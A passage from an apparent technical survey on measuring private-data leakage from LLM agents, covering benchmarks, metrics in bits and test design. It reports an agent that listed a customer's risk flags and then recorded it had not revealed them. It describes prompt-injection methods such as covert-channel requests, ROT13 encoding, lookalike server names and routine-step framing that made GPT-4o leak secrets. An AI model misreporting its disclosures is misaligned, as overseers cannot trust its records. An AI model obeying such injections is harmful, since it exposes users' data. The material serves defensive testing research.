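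*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) presents a benchmark for such cases. An agent with six tools carries out a harmless request and collects results that together, but not individually, support a sensitive conclusion about the user. Nobody is attacking the agent, and the task doesn't require the conclusion. Li and Xu cite an average leakage rate of 90% on this benchmark. Its designers built every case around a conclusion the agent could draw, so the result shows that agents combine facts but doesn't measure how often they get the chance.

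To save time, some applications also predict the next few tool calls and run them before the model's plan is final, so they send requests they turn out not to need. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The application searches for tenancy law, available apartments and loan rates, but uses only the results on tenancy law. The companies that received the other requests can still infer that the user may be short of money.

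Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect by having Claude Opus 4.7 observe the requests and pick the user's sensitive circumstance from a list. On 30 tasks with fixed plans, it was right 44% of the time when the application sent only the requests it needed, and 97% when the application also sent its guesses. When an LLM planned the calls, the observer was right 49% of the time with the guesses included, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the planner. Deleting the abandoned requests afterwards made no difference, since the observer had already seen them.

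Plain mistakes can also raise leakage. Baek and colleagues found agents that sent onboarding emails to addresses they had made up instead of looking them up. Eight times, an agent used an address at the wrong domain for a fictional employee called Maria Rodriguez. In a real deployment, the owner of that domain could have read the email.

### Code that filters and code that leaks

Many applications let the model write a program that calls several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. With separate calls, each result normally enters the model's context in full. A program can process the results and return only the final output.

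Suppose the support assistant can query the customer database, and an employee asks how many of the company's 500 customers disputed a payment last month. An ordinary tool call might put all 500 records in the context, and any of them could end up in a later web request. A program can instead count the disputes where the data is and return only "37". That count is one of 501 possible numbers, so it reveals at most about 9 bits about the records. Even if the next web page contains an injected instruction, the model can leak only that number unless it writes another program.

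A total can still be revealing if it covers very few people. If the program counts one named customer's disputes and returns 1, it has disclosed that the customer has a dispute.

The model can just as easily write a program that reads all 500 records and sends them to an outside server. The records then never pass through the model's context, so a monitor that checks only what the model reads and writes would have to detect the leak from the program's code.

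*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of these two designs for MCP, lists this kind of transfer among the threats of generated code. It also lists programs that read files outside their intended scope, for example by following a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). An attacker can influence the program through a tool's output or an error message that causes the model to change its plan.

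Code is easier to check in advance than text. Metere separates the scripts that come with an agent's instructions from the model that decides when to run them. An analyst can read a script to work out which files and servers it might use, but can't do the same for a model, because its output varies and depends on everything in its context.

When the model writes a program during a task, the application can inspect the program before running it. But the model has already read the private context, so the program might contain the customer's account number as a constant, for instance. If an outside company runs or stores the program, the number has leaked before the program executes.

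Even a program that sends no private text can reveal private facts through its behaviour. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), a tool for checking MCP software, records a program's output, error messages, exit status and running time. An outsider may also be able to count its network requests. All of these can depend on a secret:

- If the program fetches one page of a payment company's website for each disputed payment, the payment company can count the disputes.
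- If the program stops at an unexpected value, the error message may quote the value.
- If the program searches a list and stops at the first match, its running time indicates roughly where the customer is in the list.

An attacker can exploit this with an injected instruction. For example, the instruction could make the program fetch a harmless page only if the first digit of the account number is even. The request contains nothing private, but its presence or absence reveals one bit to the site's owner. The inequality still holds because *Y* covers everything the attacker observes, including the absence of a request.

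Generated text can also leak information through indirect signals, which security researchers call side channels. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an observer who can watch a user's encrypted traffic but not decrypt it. A chatbot usually sends its reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Trained classifiers could infer from the sizes and timing of these pieces whether the conversation was about a particular sensitive topic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that traffic patterns also reveal which specialised agent someone is using. Regular use of an agent for diagnosing disease, for example, suggests that the user is a doctor.

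The owner of a website can see much more of a web agent's activity than packet sizes. According to *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), an agent's legitimate actions on a website can reveal private context even if it never transmits sensitive text. Most existing defences miss this leak because they check for forbidden data or for actions that don't fit the task.

### How much leaks without an attacker

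Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much private data gets out when nobody is trying to steal it.

Huang and colleagues found few leaks in their tool experiment once they removed the extraction cues from their prompts. Those cues were words such as "exact", "verbatim" and "raw json", or instructions to put data into a visible field. With the resulting control prompts, the share of trials that leaked at least one private item was as follows:

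| Model | Tool arguments | Echoed results |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.0% |

In total, there were 20 leaks in 1,500 trials. Zero leaks in 150 trials is still compatible with a true leak rate of about 2%.

A later test by the same researchers casts some doubt on the control range of 0% to 6.7%. When they tested which components of their attack mattered, MiniMax-M2.7 leaked information through echoed results in 12% of trials with the control prompts and only 3.3% with the full attack. In the main experiment, the rates for the same model and channel were 0.7% with the controls and 37% with the attack. These figures are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that the control rate depends a good deal on the exact prompts.

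An evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (Baek and colleagues) had a much less reassuring result. It tested three unnamed models on 12 realistic tasks, such as welcoming new employees, answering delivery questions, handling refunds and writing public help pages from internal records. The agents had to read data that included passwords, health details, customers' phone numbers and private remarks about a business partner. No task involved prompt injection or a compromised tool.

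Each institute designed six tasks and built its own software to run all 12. The agents worked step by step with databases, email, calendars and files, and another LLM played the user. Each model attempted each task ten times in each institute's software, for 720 runs in all. For every task, the researchers wrote specific criteria for correct work and for safe handling of data, for example that no email contained API keys. An LLM judged each run against these criteria, using the full record of tool calls. People also checked a sample of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99% of criteria for the Singapore runs and 96% for the Korean ones.

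The share of runs that met every safety criterion varied with the model and the tasks:

| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's software | Singapore's tasks, Korea's software | Korea's tasks, Singapore's software | Korea's tasks, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 57% | 46% | 40% |
| B | 100% | 98% | 60% | 53% |
| C | 55% | 47% | 37% | 38% |

Of the 678 runs that the researchers could score for safety, 287 (42%) broke at least one safety criterion. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15% to 58%.

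Models that completed a task correctly sometimes still handled its data unsafely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's software, models A and C met every correctness criterion for this task, but none of their runs was fully safe. Model B was slightly less accurate but kept the supplier's details private in every run.

In a refund task, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on the account. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them, so its record could not be used as evidence of what it had disclosed.

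Several differences between the studies explain the gap between about 1% and 42%, and the most important is probably what the tasks required. Huang and colleagues' control prompts gave the model no reason to mention a secret, and the secrets in their published examples had labels such as "private code" and "passphrase". The agents in the institutes' evaluation also handled obvious secrets like passwords fairly well. They had more trouble when they needed to send only part of a document, or when a detail was suitable for one recipient but not another. The 80% violation rate that Fu and Fu found also comes from tasks of this kind.

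The two studies also counted different things. Huang and colleagues looked for particular private items in one visible place after a single query. The institutes applied about five safety criteria to each run, often after dozens of steps, and counted the run as unsafe if it failed any of them. On Singapore's tasks in Korea's software, model A met 88% of the safety criteria that applied but was fully safe in 57% of runs. An average of 4.2 criteria applied to each run, so if failures were independent, an agent that passed each criterion 88% of the time would pass all of them in about 58% of runs.

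The 42% figure overstates how often data reached someone outside the organisation, because not every broken criterion was an external leak. One task counted it as unsafe to include a user's access token in an email to a colleague, which an outsider might never see.

Finally, the description "without an attacker" fits the delivery task only loosely. The customer who demands the supplier's prices has no technical skill but is still trying to get information that the company wants to keep private. Many customers like this would use a support assistant that was open to the public.

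The control prompts produced low leak rates, which shows that the attack prompts caused most of the leakage in Huang and colleagues' main experiment. But those low rates are a poor estimate of what an application leaks in everyday use. To estimate everyday leakage for the support assistant, a tester would need tasks like logging a dispute with an outside payment company, where the message has to include the account number but not the rest of the customer's record.

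## Choosing a measure: counts, rates and bits

The two estimates of everyday leakage, about 1% and 42%, are both failure rates. They don't measure how much data got out, or how many attempts an attacker would need to collect all of it. Measuring those requires other metrics, most of which are simple to define but easy to misread.

### From the data store to the attacker

Huang and colleagues define their measures on a general model of an application, which they call CIPL (Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage). It follows private data through six stages, shown here for the support assistant:

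1. **Source.** The company keeps a store of customer records.
2. **Selection.** The application picks the private items for this request, here one customer's name, email address, account number and dispute note.
3. **Assembly.** The application puts those items into the context with its instructions and the web page.
4. **Execution.** The model writes a summary and perhaps some tool calls, and the application runs the calls.
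5. **Observation.** The attacker sees part of the result, such as a request that reaches the page author's server.
6. **Extraction.** A fixed rule turns what the attacker saw into a list of recovered items.

Internal exposure is the list of items after the second stage, and external leakage is the list after the sixth. A tester compares the two lists.

The tester also has to decide what counts as an item. Huang and colleagues used whole records when they tested an agent's memory, but argument fields and echoed results when they tested tools. Suppose a customer record has four fields and the assistant sends only the account number to the attacker. The test finds no leak if an item is a whole record, but finds that one item in four leaked if each field is an item. Two studies that define an item differently can therefore report very different rates for the same behaviour.

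### Five measures

This example uses three trials to show how the measures work. Each letter stands for a private item, and the application selects two items in each trial.

| Trial | Items selected | Items recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | a |
| 2 | b, c | b, c |
| 3 | a, d | none |

Huang and colleagues calculate five numbers from data like these:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
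| Items exposed | Number of different items selected over all trials | 4 |
| Items extracted | Number of different items recovered over all trials | 3 |
| Extraction efficiency | Items extracted, divided by the total number of selections | 3/6 |
| Complete-leak rate | Share of trials in which the attacker recovered every selected item | 1/3 |
| Any-leak rate | Share of trials in which the attacker recovered at least one item | 2/3 |

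The application selected item b twice, so item b adds two to the number of selections but only one to the number of items exposed. The number of selections is the attacker's budget of three trials with two items each.

The first three measures describe a whole series of queries, so they suit attacks that aim to copy a database. The two rates describe a typical single query. An application that always selects the same two items could have an any-leak rate of 100% and still release only two items, however many queries the attacker sent.

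Huang and colleagues also report how many trials ended in a software error. A trial that crashes leaks nothing, so without this number an unreliable application could look safe.

### How the counts and rates can mislead

The maximum extraction efficiency depends on the size of the data store. In Huang and colleagues' tool test, the store held five records and each of 30 queries selected two, for a total of 60 selections. An attacker who recovered all five records would score 5/60, or 0.083, the highest possible score. One model leaked through echoed results in 37% of trials and another in every trial, but both scored 0.083 because the attacker eventually recovered all five records from each.

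Overlap between queries also lowers the score. In one of the memory tests, 30 queries each selected four records from a store of 200. Many selected the same records, so the 120 selections covered only 55 different ones. The attacker recovered all 55, but the efficiency was 0.46 (55/120). Dividing the items extracted by the items exposed gives a clearer figure, which is 55/55 here and 3/4 in the three-trial example.

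The complete-leak rate has a different flaw. Huang and colleagues count a trial as a complete leak if the recovered items include every selected item, which is automatically true when the application selected nothing. Adding two trials with nothing selected and nothing recovered to the example would raise the complete-leak rate from 1/3 to 3/5 and lower the any-leak rate from 2/3 to 2/5. The complete-leak rate would then exceed the any-leak rate, which makes no sense. This did not affect the published results, because every query selected a fixed number of items, but it would affect a test on real traffic, where many requests need no private data. The tester should leave trials with nothing selected out of the complete-leak rate and report how many there were.

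The complete-leak rate also depends on how many items each trial selects. Huang and colleagues tested an application that answers questions from a small store of documents. When it selected one document per query, three of the five models leaked that document in 80% of trials. When it selected two, the same three models never leaked both, although their any-leak rate stayed at 80%. Their complete-leak rate fell because a complete leak now required two documents instead of one, not because the models had become safer in any useful sense.

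The wording of the queries probably explains much of this drop. The published examples ask for "the exact private sentence", although the context held two. When a simpler prompt asked for a dump of the data, Qwen3.5-Plus went from no complete leaks to complete leaks in every trial. A complete-leak rate may therefore be low only because the queries didn't ask for all the private data.

A rate per item is less sensitive to these choices. It is the number of selected items that leaked, counting repeats, divided by the number of selections. In the three-trial example, this rate and the efficiency are both 3/6. If the attacker had recovered b instead of a in the first trial, the rate would still be 3/6, but the efficiency would fall to 2/6 because b leaks again in the second trial.

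### What exact matching misses

All of these measures depend on the rule that decides whether an item has leaked. The usual rule is exact matching, where software searches the visible text for each private item. To find out what this misses, Huang and colleagues labelled 200 outputs from their main experiments by hand. A label of 0 meant an attacker could recover nothing private, 1 meant a partial leak, and 2 meant the output revealed the core of the secret in a usable form.

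| Exact matching | Human label | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 2 (complete) | 88 |
| No leak | 1 (partial) | 12 |
| No leak | 0 (none) | 100 |

Exact matching found 88 of the 100 leaks and raised no false alarms. With a sample of this size, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. Huang and colleagues say the sample is too small to break down by application or model, so the miss rate may be different for tool calls.

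In their one published example of a missed leak, the private record was a label followed by a secret phrase for approving wire transfers. The model returned the phrase word for word but left out the label, so the text didn't match the whole record. A search for the phrase alone would have caught it. The annotators called this leak partial, although an attacker could have used the phrase as returned. In another example, they labelled an output complete when it contained only one of the two selected items. Their 44% rate of "complete" leaks therefore can't be compared with the complete-leak rate defined above.

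Matching can also be too strict if a secret leaks in fragments. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a small model on the user's device that drafts text for a larger cloud model to check. They hid a random six-digit code in a private document. The code never appeared in the final answers, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in drafts that the larger model rejected. The researchers call this a lower bound because they did not count sessions in which only some digits arrived.

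Exact matching is sometimes enough. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) measured how often models repeat personal data in their reasoning, using a search that ignored capitalization and spaces. The researchers also looked for partial leaks, but whenever a model leaked an item, it leaked the whole item. A model has little reason to paraphrase a name or phone number, but it can much more easily reword a note about a disputed payment.

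A text search cannot find a leak that occurs when an assistant leaves text unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider creates a shared page of true and false statements about somebody's private affairs and asks an assistant to clean it up. The assistant refuses to delete the true statements, so the outsider learns which ones to believe even though the assistant has written nothing private. The attack had a leak rate of 34.7% against an agent with live email and document tools and a prompt-based privacy check. To detect such leaks, a tester has to compare the final state of the page with the facts.

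A second model can help measure leaks like these, as well as paraphrases. *SNEAK* (2026) gives an observer model a message and a list of candidate words, one of which is the secret. The leakage score is the probability that the observer assigns to the secret. With eight candidates, a random guess would have a 12.5% chance of being right, so a message that raises the probability to 50% makes it four times as high. A tester could test the support assistant the same way, by showing an observer one real dispute note and seven invented ones, along with everything the attacker can see. This method also tends to understate the leak, because a low score may only mean that the observer is weak.

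### Leakage in bits

Counting leaked items gives an account number and a yes-or-no flag the same weight. Bits measure both on one scale, by how much information each reveals, and can also measure partial leaks.

The starting point is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret *S* before seeing anything, which is its entropy, *H*(*S*). *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) explains entropy as the average number of questions needed to find the exact value with the best strategy. If a secret has *m* equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ *m* bits. Mutual information, which set the ceiling on leakage in the last section, is a difference between two entropies:

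*I*(*S*; *Y*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *Y*).

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker has seen the output *Y*. Suppose a dispute belongs to one of eight equally likely categories, so the category has an entropy of 3 bits. If a tool call narrows it down to two equally likely categories, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the call has leaked 2 bits.

Mutual information depends on how likely each secret is and on how the application behaves. Channel capacity removes this dependence. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) defines capacity as the largest mutual information over all possible input distributions. It describes the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model completely and uses the best possible encoding.

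The worst-case leak from a tool call is easy to calculate, because an observer who can distinguish *M* outcomes learns at most log₂ *M* bits. Metere used this argument to limit what an attacker learns from the choice of operation, and it applies equally to the values in a field. If a tool has a single field that accepts one of eight values, the model can send any of the eight or make no call, which gives nine outcomes. Each opportunity to call the tool therefore leaks at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Leaking a 128-bit cryptographic key would take at least 41 opportunities.

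A free-text field, by contrast, can hold the entire key in 22 Base64 characters. Each character has 64 possible values, so it carries up to 6 bits. The next table compares several types of field, counting "no call" as an outcome for each.

| Field in the tool call | Most bits per opportunity | Opportunities for a nine-digit account number | Opportunities for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.58 | 19 | 81 |
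| One of eight values | 3.17 | 10 | 41 |
| A date within one year | 8.52 | 4 | 16 |
| A whole number up to one million | 19.9 | 2 | 7 |
| Text of 22 base64 characters | 132 | 1 | 1 |

These limits hold only if the tester has counted everything the observer can see. If the observer can also tell in which second of a ten-second period a call arrived, they can distinguish 80 possible calls instead of eight. Including "no call", there are 81 possible outcomes, or 6.34 bits per opportunity, so leaking the key takes only 21 opportunities. An observer who can't tell when an opportunity passed without a call learns only from the eight values, so leaking the key takes 43 calls.

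### Average leakage and the risk of one correct guess

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a serious leak. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes that the measure suits a channel that is used many times, whereas an attacker may see only one output or a few. For that situation, researchers use min-entropy leakage, which is the logarithm of the factor by which an observation increases the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt.

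The two measures can rank the same pair of leaks in opposite orders. Suppose one version of an application sends the whole nine-digit account number in one message out of ten, at random, and nothing private in the others. Another version sends only the last digit, but in every message.

| What the application sends | Mutual information per message | Chance of guessing the number after one message | Min-entropy leakage |
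|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number in one message out of ten | 3.0 bits | 10% | 26.6 bits |
| Last digit in every message | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100 million | 3.3 bits |

Measured by mutual information, the version that always sends the last digit leaks slightly more than the version that occasionally sends the whole number. Most people would still rather use it, because an attacker who has one digit is far from knowing the full number. The difference grows with repetition. After 20 messages, there is an 88% chance that the second version has revealed the whole number, while the first has still revealed only one digit. Multiplying the bits per message by the number of messages gives an upper limit on the total leak, and the real leak may stay far below it.

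The same problem affects developers who set a budget in bits. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A budget of 4 nats allows an attacker up to a 34% chance of guessing the code, even though it covers less than a third of that information. An application could stay within the budget by revealing the right code about a third of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It is safer to choose an acceptable chance of a correct guess and work out the budget from that.

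### From bits to a number of queries

Attackers with more than one try can accumulate small leaks. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for the least number of queries, *N*, that an attack needs:

*N* = log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*.

Here *ε* is the risk of failure that the attacker accepts, and *I* is the mutual information per query. The argument is that *N* queries can supply at most *N* × *I* bits, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies. Halving the leak per query doubles the number of queries the attacker needs, and reducing the risk of failure from 1% to 0.01% also only doubles that number.

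Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to extract a hidden system prompt, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that they had made a model unlearn. The attacker saw the answer alone, or the answer with the model's written reasoning, the probabilities of its tokens, or both. For each combination, the researchers trained a small network to estimate *I* and counted the queries until the attack succeeded.

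If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, a graph of the two on logarithmic scales should have a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. For attacks that only reworded a fixed list of prompts, they were between −0.32 and 0.26, so these attackers gained little from a larger leak. An adaptive attacker needed about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible, about a hundred when token probabilities were also visible, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. In Kaneko and Baldwin's table, the adaptive slope for DeepSeek-R1 differs significantly from −1 (*p* = 0.039), although they say that none did. At −1.03, it is too close to −1 for the difference to matter in practice.

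These results support the general pattern, but none of the attacks used tool calls, so they don't supply numbers for a tool-using application. The researchers estimated how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not how many bits of the hidden text it contained.

The formula can overestimate the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. If a reply states a yes-or-no secret outright, it carries 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives nearly seven for a 1% risk of failure. It is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude when each reply gives only weak, noisy evidence about such a secret.

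For long secrets the formula has the opposite fault, since the size of the secret doesn't appear in it. With the eight-value field, it gives three calls for a 128-bit key. Kaneko and Baldwin derive another version for a secret with *K* equally likely values:

*N* ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

With a 1% risk of failure, this version gives 40 calls for the key, close to the 41 from direct counting. It is the right version for keys, passwords and account numbers.

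*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* gives a similar rule. If each answer leaks *b* bits, an attacker needs roughly *H*(*S*)/*b* answers to learn the whole secret. In a simulation, about *n* yes-or-no questions recovered an *n*-bit key with more than 99% success. An attacker can therefore extract a 128-bit key with about 128 well-chosen questions, even if the application only answers yes or no.

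### Estimating bits from a limited number of trials

Capacity follows from the design of a tool, but a tester has to estimate the actual leak from data. The usual method is to plant a random secret, let a receiver try to decode it from the visible output, and repeat. The tester then makes a table of how often each true value occurred with each decoded value. Mutual information follows from the proportions in the table:

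*I* = Σ *p*(*s*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*s*, *y*) / (*p*(*s*) *p*(*y*))].

The sum covers every cell, with *s* the true value and *y* the decoded one.

Estimates from small samples are too high on average, because chance alone produces some apparent connection between the two values. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, deals with this in testing software that inspects an agent's outgoing messages. He applies the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts

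(*r* − 1)(*c* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2)

from the estimate, where *r* and *c* are the numbers of rows and columns in the table and *N* is now the number of trials. If the result is negative, he reports zero.

Suppose a tester plants one random bit in each of 100 trials, half zeros and half ones, and the receiver gets 55% of the zeros and 55% of the ones right, an ordinary result for guessing by coin toss. The uncorrected estimate of the leak is 0.0072 bits. The correction for this two-by-two table is also 0.0072 bits, so the corrected estimate is zero.

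The bias grows quickly with the size of the table. With eight possible secrets and eight possible decoded values, the correction for 100 trials is 0.35 bits, so a channel that leaks nothing would typically seem to leak about a third of a bit. With 64 of each, the correction would be almost 29 bits, although a secret with 64 possible values contains only 6 bits. The correction is then meaningless, and the tester needs either many more trials or fewer possible secrets.

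The receiver's accuracy is a poor substitute for mutual information. A common shortcut is to assume that the channel flips each bit with a fixed probability, then calculate the capacity from the share of correct answers. Metere points out that this gives a small positive leak even when the output is constant and carries no information, because accuracy in a finite sample is rarely exactly 50%. The error can be much larger when one value of the secret is more common than the other. If 90% of customers have no open dispute, a receiver that always answers "no dispute" is right 90% of the time, so the shortcut gives 0.53 bits even though the true leak is zero.

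The corrected estimate still applies only to the decoder that the tester tried. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that a successful attack gives a lower bound on leakage, since another attacker might do better. The paper avoids this limit by using a set of possible secrets small enough to list. It computes the exact probability of each secret after every output, then averages the remaining uncertainty over many sessions. This estimates the leak itself, with only sampling error. A tester could do something similar with planted secrets, but would need the model's probability of writing the same output given each possible secret, which many hosted models don't provide.

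### Matching the measure to the decision

A tool with an enormous capacity, such as the support assistant's fetch tool, can still have a very low any-leak rate if the model resists the attacks in the test. A developer choosing between two models needs the rate, since the capacity is the same for both. The capacity is the better measure for deciding whether to let the model write addresses at all, because a new attack could suddenly raise the rate without any change to the tool.

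| Decision | Most useful measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a leak of even one item likely enough to delay release? | Any-leak rate | Number of trials, and the highest true rate they are compatible with |
| Could an attacker get everything needed to impersonate a customer? | Complete-leak rate for the necessary items | Items selected per trial, and trials with none |
| How much of the database could a persistent user copy? | Items extracted as a share of items exposed | Size of the store and number of queries |
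| Should a fixed list of values replace a free-text field? | Capacity in bits per opportunity | Timing and anything else the observer can see |
| How many calls should the application allow? | Size of the secret divided by bits per call | Whether several callers could pool what they learn |
| Is a short code safe after one exposure? | Chance of a correct guess, or min-entropy leakage | Number of guesses the login system permits |
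| Has a defence closed a hidden channel? | Corrected mutual information | Size of the table, number of trials and decoders tried |

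## Building the test: planted secrets, matched runs and attack effort

To calculate any of these measures, a tester needs trials with a known secret, a full record of what the attacker could see, and a way to tell whether the attack caused the leak. The usual approach is to build an imitation of the application with made-up data and harmless tools. For the support assistant, the procedure has six steps:

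1. Invent a customer and put the record in the context. Use a new random account number for each trial, so that any number found later identifies the trial it came from.
2. Replace the tools with recorders. The fetch tool returns a stored page. The post tool saves the address and data it receives, sends nothing, and reports success.
3. Write down what counts as a leak before running anything.
4. Run each task twice, once with a clean page and once with a copy that contains an injected instruction.
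5. Add a positive control, which is a case that should produce a known result, to check that the test works.
6. Repeat the pairs of runs with several wordings of the attack, several times each, on more than one day.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim gave a model a secret and a web page to summarise. The experiment is simple enough to show what each step contributes.

### The secret and the recorders

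Rahman and Kim planted a made-up token that unlocks nothing, and their posting tool never opens a network connection, so even a successful attack harms nobody. The token is also unlikely to appear in normal text, so a simple search for it produces almost no false alarms. A short secret is more likely to cause them. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) used a random four-digit number, which a model could also write as a year or a price.

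However, a distinctive string makes a filter look better than it is, because no ordinary message contains anything similar for the filter to block by mistake. Rahman and Kim say their own filter's false-alarm rate of zero is close to true by definition. They suggest testing with a secret made of ordinary words, or one the application may legitimately send to a second destination.

Recorders have to return something believable, or the attack stops halfway. *InjecAgent*, an older set of test scenarios, includes attacks in which the agent first looks up private data with one tool and then sends it with another. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) adapted 126 of these and took the result of the first call from a prepared cache, so the agent could make the second call without touching an outside system. It also used ordinary tasks that a program can check, such as counting bullet points or copying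 a paragraph exactly, so the test could measure whether the agent had done its job as well as whether it had obeyed the attacker.

Recorders miss the image requests that the employee's browser sends, so the tester should also open each reply in a real browser and log the traffic, or run a stand-in for the attacker's server, as Lan and colleagues did.

### Deciding in advance what counts

The agent in Rahman and Kim's test receives the policy, the task, the secret and the page, then writes a single action, which either posts data or ends the task with a reply. Because there is only one action to check, a program can apply their definition of a leak (the secret in the reply, or in data posted to an untrusted host) to every model in the same way. But a real agent might try again after an error or send the secret in several pieces, and the test doesn't cover either case.

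Longer tests often need a judge, usually another LLM, to decide whether a leak occurred. Suppose the judge catches a share *T* of the real leaks and wrongly flags a share *F* of the safe runs. If the true leak rate is *p*, the measured rate will on average be

*T* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In its example, both systems fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe outputs, but catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe outputs. Testers should therefore check a judge by hand on each model separately. Exact matching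 has a milder form of the same problem. At the 12% miss rate in Huang and colleagues' sample, a true rate of 50% would appear as 44%.

The definition also has to include how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a success rate of 1% if each try counts separately. If the attacker gets 392 tries and needs only one success, the rate is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because the researchers in a well-known study gave their own attack that many tries and a rival attack one, then concluded that their own was better.

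Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain harmful requests on Llama 2, an old chat model. With 50 tries per request and a very random setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about the same number of tries, although with a different judge. Most of that attack's apparent success may therefore have come from repeated tries rather than its method. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers can rarely correct such a comparison afterwards without very detailed logs, so a tester should keep the result of every try and not only the totals.

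### Clean runs and poisoned runs

Rahman and Kim count an attack as successful only if the assistant leaks the secret in the poisoned run but not in the clean run. Without the clean run, every attack would appear to succeed against an assistant that pasted the customer's record into every call.

This rule works well if clean runs almost never leak. If they sometimes do, it counts some accidental leaks as successful attacks. Suppose the support assistant leaks in 20% of runs whatever the page contains. In 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, the clean run will be safe and the poisoned run will leak, so an injection with no effect will seem to succeed 16% of the time. A leak in the clean run only will be just as common. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the correct answer of zero, so a tester should report both shares.

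The clean and poisoned pages should be identical apart from the injected passage. If the poisoned page is also longer or covers a different dispute, the tester can't tell which difference affected the result.

### Positive controls and failed runs

A test can find no leaks because the recorder is broken, the model never read the page, or the model can't do what the attacker wants. Rahman and Kim used two kinds of check to rule out such explanations.

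The first check concerned a published defence that fine-tunes a model to ignore injected instructions. The defended model still leaked in their test, but that might have meant only that they had installed the defence wrongly. So they tried a standard injection of the type it was designed to stop. The undefended model followed the injection in all 20 trials and the defended model in none, so the defence was working and the leaks were real failures.

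The other check covered attacks designed to extract the secret in encoded form. Pages with instructions to use ROT13, a simple letter substitution, succeeded in every trial against GPT-4o. Two other encodings, a different letter shift and base32, never produced a leak. When the researchers asked the model directly to encode the secret, it got the letter shift right every time but failed at base32 in all ten attempts. The base32 result therefore shows only that this model couldn't do the encoding, and a more capable model might leak. The model could do the letter shift but didn't follow the instruction as worded on the page, so different wording might work.

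A model can also look safe because it is bad at using tools. Evertz and colleagues tested the smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion parameters, on direct requests for a secret stored in a tool. The model leaked the secret in 16.5% of trials when a long prompt explained how to use the tools, and in 50% when it used the tool format from its training. They think the model was mostly unable to follow the long prompt.

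Failed runs therefore need their own count. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* puts a run in a separate category if the model never calls the expected tool and never produces a usable answer. For the support assistant, a tester could report 100 trials as 5 leaks, 80 completed summaries without a leak and 15 failures. The leak rate is 5% across all trials but 5.9% across the 85 that didn't fail.

### The same leak in different words

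Rahman and Kim began with ten classes of openly worded attack, including direct orders, instructions hidden in the page's code, false claims of a newer policy, and appeals to urgency. They ran 20 matched pairs for each class, and GPT-4o leaked in none of the 200 pairs.

They then rewrote one of the classes in seven ways. The attacker's goal stayed the same, but the new pages presented the leak as a routine step in handling data. Some described the secret as a technical value that a complete request had to include, and others gave the attacker's server a name similar to the trusted server's. Two of the seven pages worked in every trial, three worked in 70%, 40% and 10% of trials, and two never worked.

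The published overall rate of 40% (64 leaks in 160 trials) includes 20 trials with the original wording, which never worked. The rate for the seven rewritten pages alone is 46%. Neither average means much, because both depend on which pages the researchers happened to write. The rewritten pages show that the model's perfect score against the first ten classes was weak evidence of how it would handle other wordings. Different wordings worked on other models.

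Removing the policy against disclosure barely changed the leak rate for the rewritten pages, and GPT-4o ignored the openly worded attacks with or without the policy.

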